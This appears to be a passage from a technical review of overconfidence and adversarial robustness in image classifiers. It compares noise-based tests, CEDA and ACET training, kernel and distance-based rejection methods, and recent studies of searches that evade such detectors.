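The simplest search follows the construction in Theorem 3.1. Hein and colleagues took random noise images, multiplied every pixel value by the same factor, and looked for the smallest factor that gave some class 99.9% confidence. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 28.1 for SVHN, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100. A small amount of scaling can therefore produce false confidence, since making the noise 50% brighter was enough in about half of the MNIST trials.

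Most of the enlarged images are not valid pictures, because their pixel values exceed the maximum of 1. Hein and colleagues therefore also clipped them, setting every value above 1 to 1. Each of the four networks still gave at least 98.7% of the clipped images a confidence above 95%.

If the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1, multiplying it by 28.1 raises about 96% of the values above 1, so clipping makes the image almost entirely white. With a factor of 1.5, about a third of the values reach the maximum. A clipped image no longer lies on the ray through the original noise, so the theorem does not explain its high confidence. That confidence is evidence of a separate failure, within the range of valid images.

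### Limits on pixel values

Pearce and colleagues object that pixel values are bounded and that oversized ones are easy to check for. This is a good answer to the enlarged images, since a rule that rejects any picture with a value above 1 would catch them without rejecting any valid picture. But the clipped images pass the same check. An engineer could add a rule against nearly white pictures, but would first have to know that the classifier gives them false confidence.

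In their test on about 100 million random 9 by 9 images, the images that received the highest confidence resembled digits, which suggests that false confidence is rare among random images. The AUROC of 0.998 on noise in Hein and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this. But rarity offers little protection against a search. If one image in a hundred billion received false confidence, the random sample would probably contain none, but there would be about 24 trillion among the 2⁸¹ possible images.

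A classifier can also be highly confident about inputs that don't resemble its training data. Hein and colleagues saw nothing like a digit in the noise their search had adjusted for the MNIST network. Pearce and colleagues state that their results do not cover adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to mislead a classifier.

### Training on noise and on optimised noise

Hein and colleagues made their noise images by either filling a picture with random values or shuffling the pixels of a training picture, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. The search took 200 small steps, each chosen to increase the confidence, and could change each pixel value by up to 0.3. The average confidence on the optimised noise rounded to 1.000 for all four ordinary networks. For the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC fell from 0.827 on the original noise to 0.035 on the optimised noise.

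Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain why a search is so much more effective than random changes. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, and each pixel may change by ε, then matching the sign of every change to the sign of its weight raises the score by εmn. With random signs, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total is only εm√n if the weights all have the same size. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture, the chosen change then has about 55 times the effect of a random one. A ReLU network is linear only within each region of its input space, but the same reasoning applies roughly to small changes.

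Hein and colleagues tried two training methods to lower confidence on noise. The first, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), makes half of each training batch noise and minimises

cross-entropy on training pictures + λ·(average log confidence on noise images)

The weight λ of the second term was 1 in the experiments. With ten classes, the log confidence is 0 when the network is certain and −2.3 when it gives all classes equal probability. Minimising the sum therefore pushes the network towards equal probabilities on noise.

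The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), replaces each noise image with the most confident image that a 40-step search can find nearby:

cross-entropy on training pictures + λ·(average of the largest log confidence within 0.3 of each noise image)

The table gives the AUROC for the networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the last row, a search changed each pixel value in CIFAR-10 test pictures by up to 0.1 to cause mistakes.

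| Test images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| Noise | 0.827 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Optimised noise | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.999 |
| Altered CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.034 | 0.014 | 0.512 |

CEDA taught the network to reject noise but not images close to it, and the network's average confidence on optimised noise was still 0.985. ACET lowered this to 0.112, close to the ideal of 0.1. Neither method reduced the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. CEDA was enough on MNIST, where its AUROC on optimised noise was 0.998, but it failed on the other three datasets.

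ACET scored 0.999 on a test much like its training. Both used the same kind of noise and the same limit of 0.3, although the test search took five times as many steps. The test in the last row of the table is harder because the search starts from real pictures, which ACET never altered during training. ACET's AUROC there is close to chance, though far better than that of the other two networks. ACET also did not make pictures from CIFAR-100 easier to reject.

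Neither method removes the asymptotic overconfidence. Both change the weights but not the architecture, so the logits are still linear far from the training data and the confidence still tends to one. Training can at most increase the distance at which the overconfidence appears. With ACET, the median factor in the scaling experiment rose from 1.5 to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, from 28.1 to 49.8 on SVHN and from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, but it stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

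ACET had a larger effect on valid images. After clipping, none of the MNIST or CIFAR-100 images had a confidence above 95%, and only 3.4% of the CIFAR-10 images did, but half of the SVHN images still did. On CIFAR-100, ACET eliminated the false confidence on clipped images but did not change the typical factor at which unclipped images receive it.

### Kernels on raw pixels

Goodfellow and colleagues ran similar tests on a classifier that applies kernels directly to the pixels of MNIST digits. They altered each digit in a single step, changing every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that most increased the loss. A softmax classifier without hidden layers then misclassified 99.9% of the digits, with an average confidence of 79.3% in its mistakes. The kernel classifier misclassified 55.4%, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. An average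 of 1.2% means that at most 12% of the mistakes can have a confidence above 10%, so a threshold of 10% would reject most of them.

They also fed the classifiers 10,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any class a probability above 0.5. The error rate was 59.8% for the softmax classifier without hidden layers, 98.35% for a deep network with a softmax output, and 0% for the kernel classifier. About two thirds of the values in this noise lie outside the valid pixel range, so the experiment is partly another test of inputs far from the training data, where Theorem 3.2 leads us to expect low confidence.

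A single step towards a wrong label is a weak search, and it does not aim for high confidence. Even a stronger search would have little room to succeed if the kernel responds to every pixel, because only images close to a stored point would then have a high kernel value. The search would have to end at an image that looks much like that point.

Goodfellow and colleagues note that the same rigidity makes kernel units generalise badly. They tried to train deep versions, but every model that resisted altered images had a high error rate on its training data.

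### Kernels on learned features

Habib Zadeh and colleagues later managed to train such a network on MNIST, with two convolutional layers, ten features and an output that rejects inputs by distance. Without rejection, it classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly. They set the rejection threshold so that accuracy fell to 98% or 95%, then altered 100 test digits, trying to make the network classify each one as each of the other nine digits.

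The kernel network's results depended heavily on its training. With ordinary training and the 98% threshold, a search of many small steps succeeded for an average of 3.93 of the nine wrong digits, compared with 1.03 for a softmax network with the same feature extractor. But the kernel network required larger changes, with a root mean square of 0.175 per pixel, compared with 0.050 for the softmax network. Adding random noise to the training images and using the 95% threshold cut the kernel network's average to 0.03 digits, while a softmax network trained with noise averaged 1.16.

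Habib Zadeh and colleagues conclude that kernel networks are much more resistant, but their softmax network had no rejection threshold, so the two were not tested under the same rules. In the many-step search against the softmax network with ordinary training, average confidence in the wrong digit was only about 0.6, so a threshold of 0.9 would probably have rejected many of these images. However, a search can continue until the confidence is higher, as the optimised noise shows.

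A more powerful search was also applied to 200 images of grey noise. Making the softmax network classify an image as a chosen digit took changes with a root mean square of only 0.010 to 0.019 per pixel, too small to notice. For the kernel network trained with noise, at the 95% threshold, the changes averaged 0.094 and were visible, sometimes containing a faint pattern of the chosen digit. The kernel network was therefore harder to fool, and some of its errors were more understandable, but it still accepted altered noise as digits.

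Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge that inputs that should be rejected can map into an accepted part of feature space. They say this is uncommon but did not measure how often it happens. They tested only MNIST, where raw pixel distances already work fairly well, and say that tests on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are needed.

### Matching another picture's features

A kernel output on learned features has a more basic weakness, because its score depends on the input only through the features. A search can target the features of a familiar picture instead of a class label. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016) describes such a search on networks trained on ImageNet. It looks for a small change to a source picture that brings its features as close as possible to those of an unrelated guide picture.

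They limited the change to 10 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel, which is hardly visible. One network assigned 95 of 100 altered pictures to the guide's class and none to the source's class. Across six networks, between 71% and 91% of the altered pictures had the same three nearest neighbours in feature space as their guide. In two further tests, the altered features did not look abnormal among the features of natural pictures around the guide.

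This is deliberate feature collapse. Suppose the guide's features lie 0.5 from the centroid of its class and the altered picture's features lie 0.3 from the guide's. By the triangle inequality, the altered picture's features are at most 0.8 from the centroid. With the kernel exp(−distance²/2), the guide scores 0.88 and the altered picture at least 0.73, so a threshold of 0.7 accepts both.

Sabour and colleagues used networks with ordinary outputs, so their results do not show how easily a search could move the features of DUQ, whose gradient penalty discourages steep changes. Limiting how far the extractor stretches distances would help, but small changes to every pixel can add up to a large distance. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If pixel values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, changing each by 10 levels out of 255 moves the picture a distance of about 15. The features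 could therefore move by up to about 15 even if the extractor never stretched distances, which is far more than the example above needs.

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, tested the idea on OpenMax, a layer that rejects inputs by distance. OpenMax compares an image's logits with the average logits of each class and estimates the probability that the image belongs to none of them. They used eight ordinary photographs and four images of patterns or noise. OpenMax initially rejected all four pattern and noise images. For each of the twelve images, they tried to reach nearly all 1,000 classes.

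One search pushed the logit of the wrong class very high and the others very low. It succeeded for at least 99% of the classes with a softmax, but for only 64.5% to 91.0% with OpenMax, depending on the image. Extreme logits are far from every class average, so a distance-based rejector is more likely to reject them. The other search aimed at the average logits of the wrong class and succeeded for 94.7% to 100% of the classes with OpenMax, about the same as with the softmax. In this search, OpenMax accepted even the patterns and noise as familiar objects.

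Rozsa and colleagues stopped both searches as soon as the wrong class ranked first, so they did not test how high its probability could go. In the goldfish examples that the study shows, OpenMax gave the wrong class a probability of only 6% to 37%, so an additional threshold could have rejected those inputs.

### Recent tests of distance-based rejection

Distance-based rejectors can also do badly on inputs that were not found by a search. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) discusses earlier tests on very simple and very unfamiliar images, which should be easy to detect, where Mahalanobis distances did worse than other methods. It attributes much of their uneven performance to the lengths of the feature vectors, which vary more within and between classes than the Gaussian model assumes. It proposes scaling every feature vector to the same length, which improves detection on ordinary benchmarks but, as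 noted earlier, no longer gives a closed region.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) makes large changes to an input while preserving the classifier's prediction, the reverse of the usual search for a small change that alters it. The largest changes to CIFAR-10 pictures turn recognisable objects into coloured noise, yet the classifier keeps the original label with a confidence of almost 1.

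With thresholds set to flag 5% of ordinary pictures, neither the largest softmax probability nor an energy score, which is also computed from the logits, flagged any of the altered ones. A Mahalanobis distance on the features flagged all of them. A kernel output is supposed to give this result, since the features had moved away from the training data even though the softmax confidence stayed high. But when Borji made the search account for the distance too, it evaded the detector and still kept the label every time.

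The altered pictures were still partly recognisable. A second network, not used in the search, labelled 48.5% of them correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Random noise of the same size reduced its accuracy further, to about 15%. A pilot with five people supported the claim that humans do worse than the classifier under attack, but it was too small to show whether the search's changes affect people differently from random noise of the same size.

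A distance measure can miss altered pictures even when the search that produced them didn't take the distance into account. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) studies pictures altered to mislead a detector of AI-generated images. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from each picture's features to the nearer of two class centroids, real and fake. Altered pictures were expected to lie far from both. For one detector, the distance separated altered pictures from all others with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than guessing.

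Both detectors did worse at telling the altered pictures from compressed genuine photographs, with an AUROC close to zero. Saving a genuine photograph as a JPEG moved its features further from the centroid of real pictures than the deliberate alterations did. A threshold strict enough to reject the altered pictures would therefore also have rejected nearly all the compressed genuine ones.
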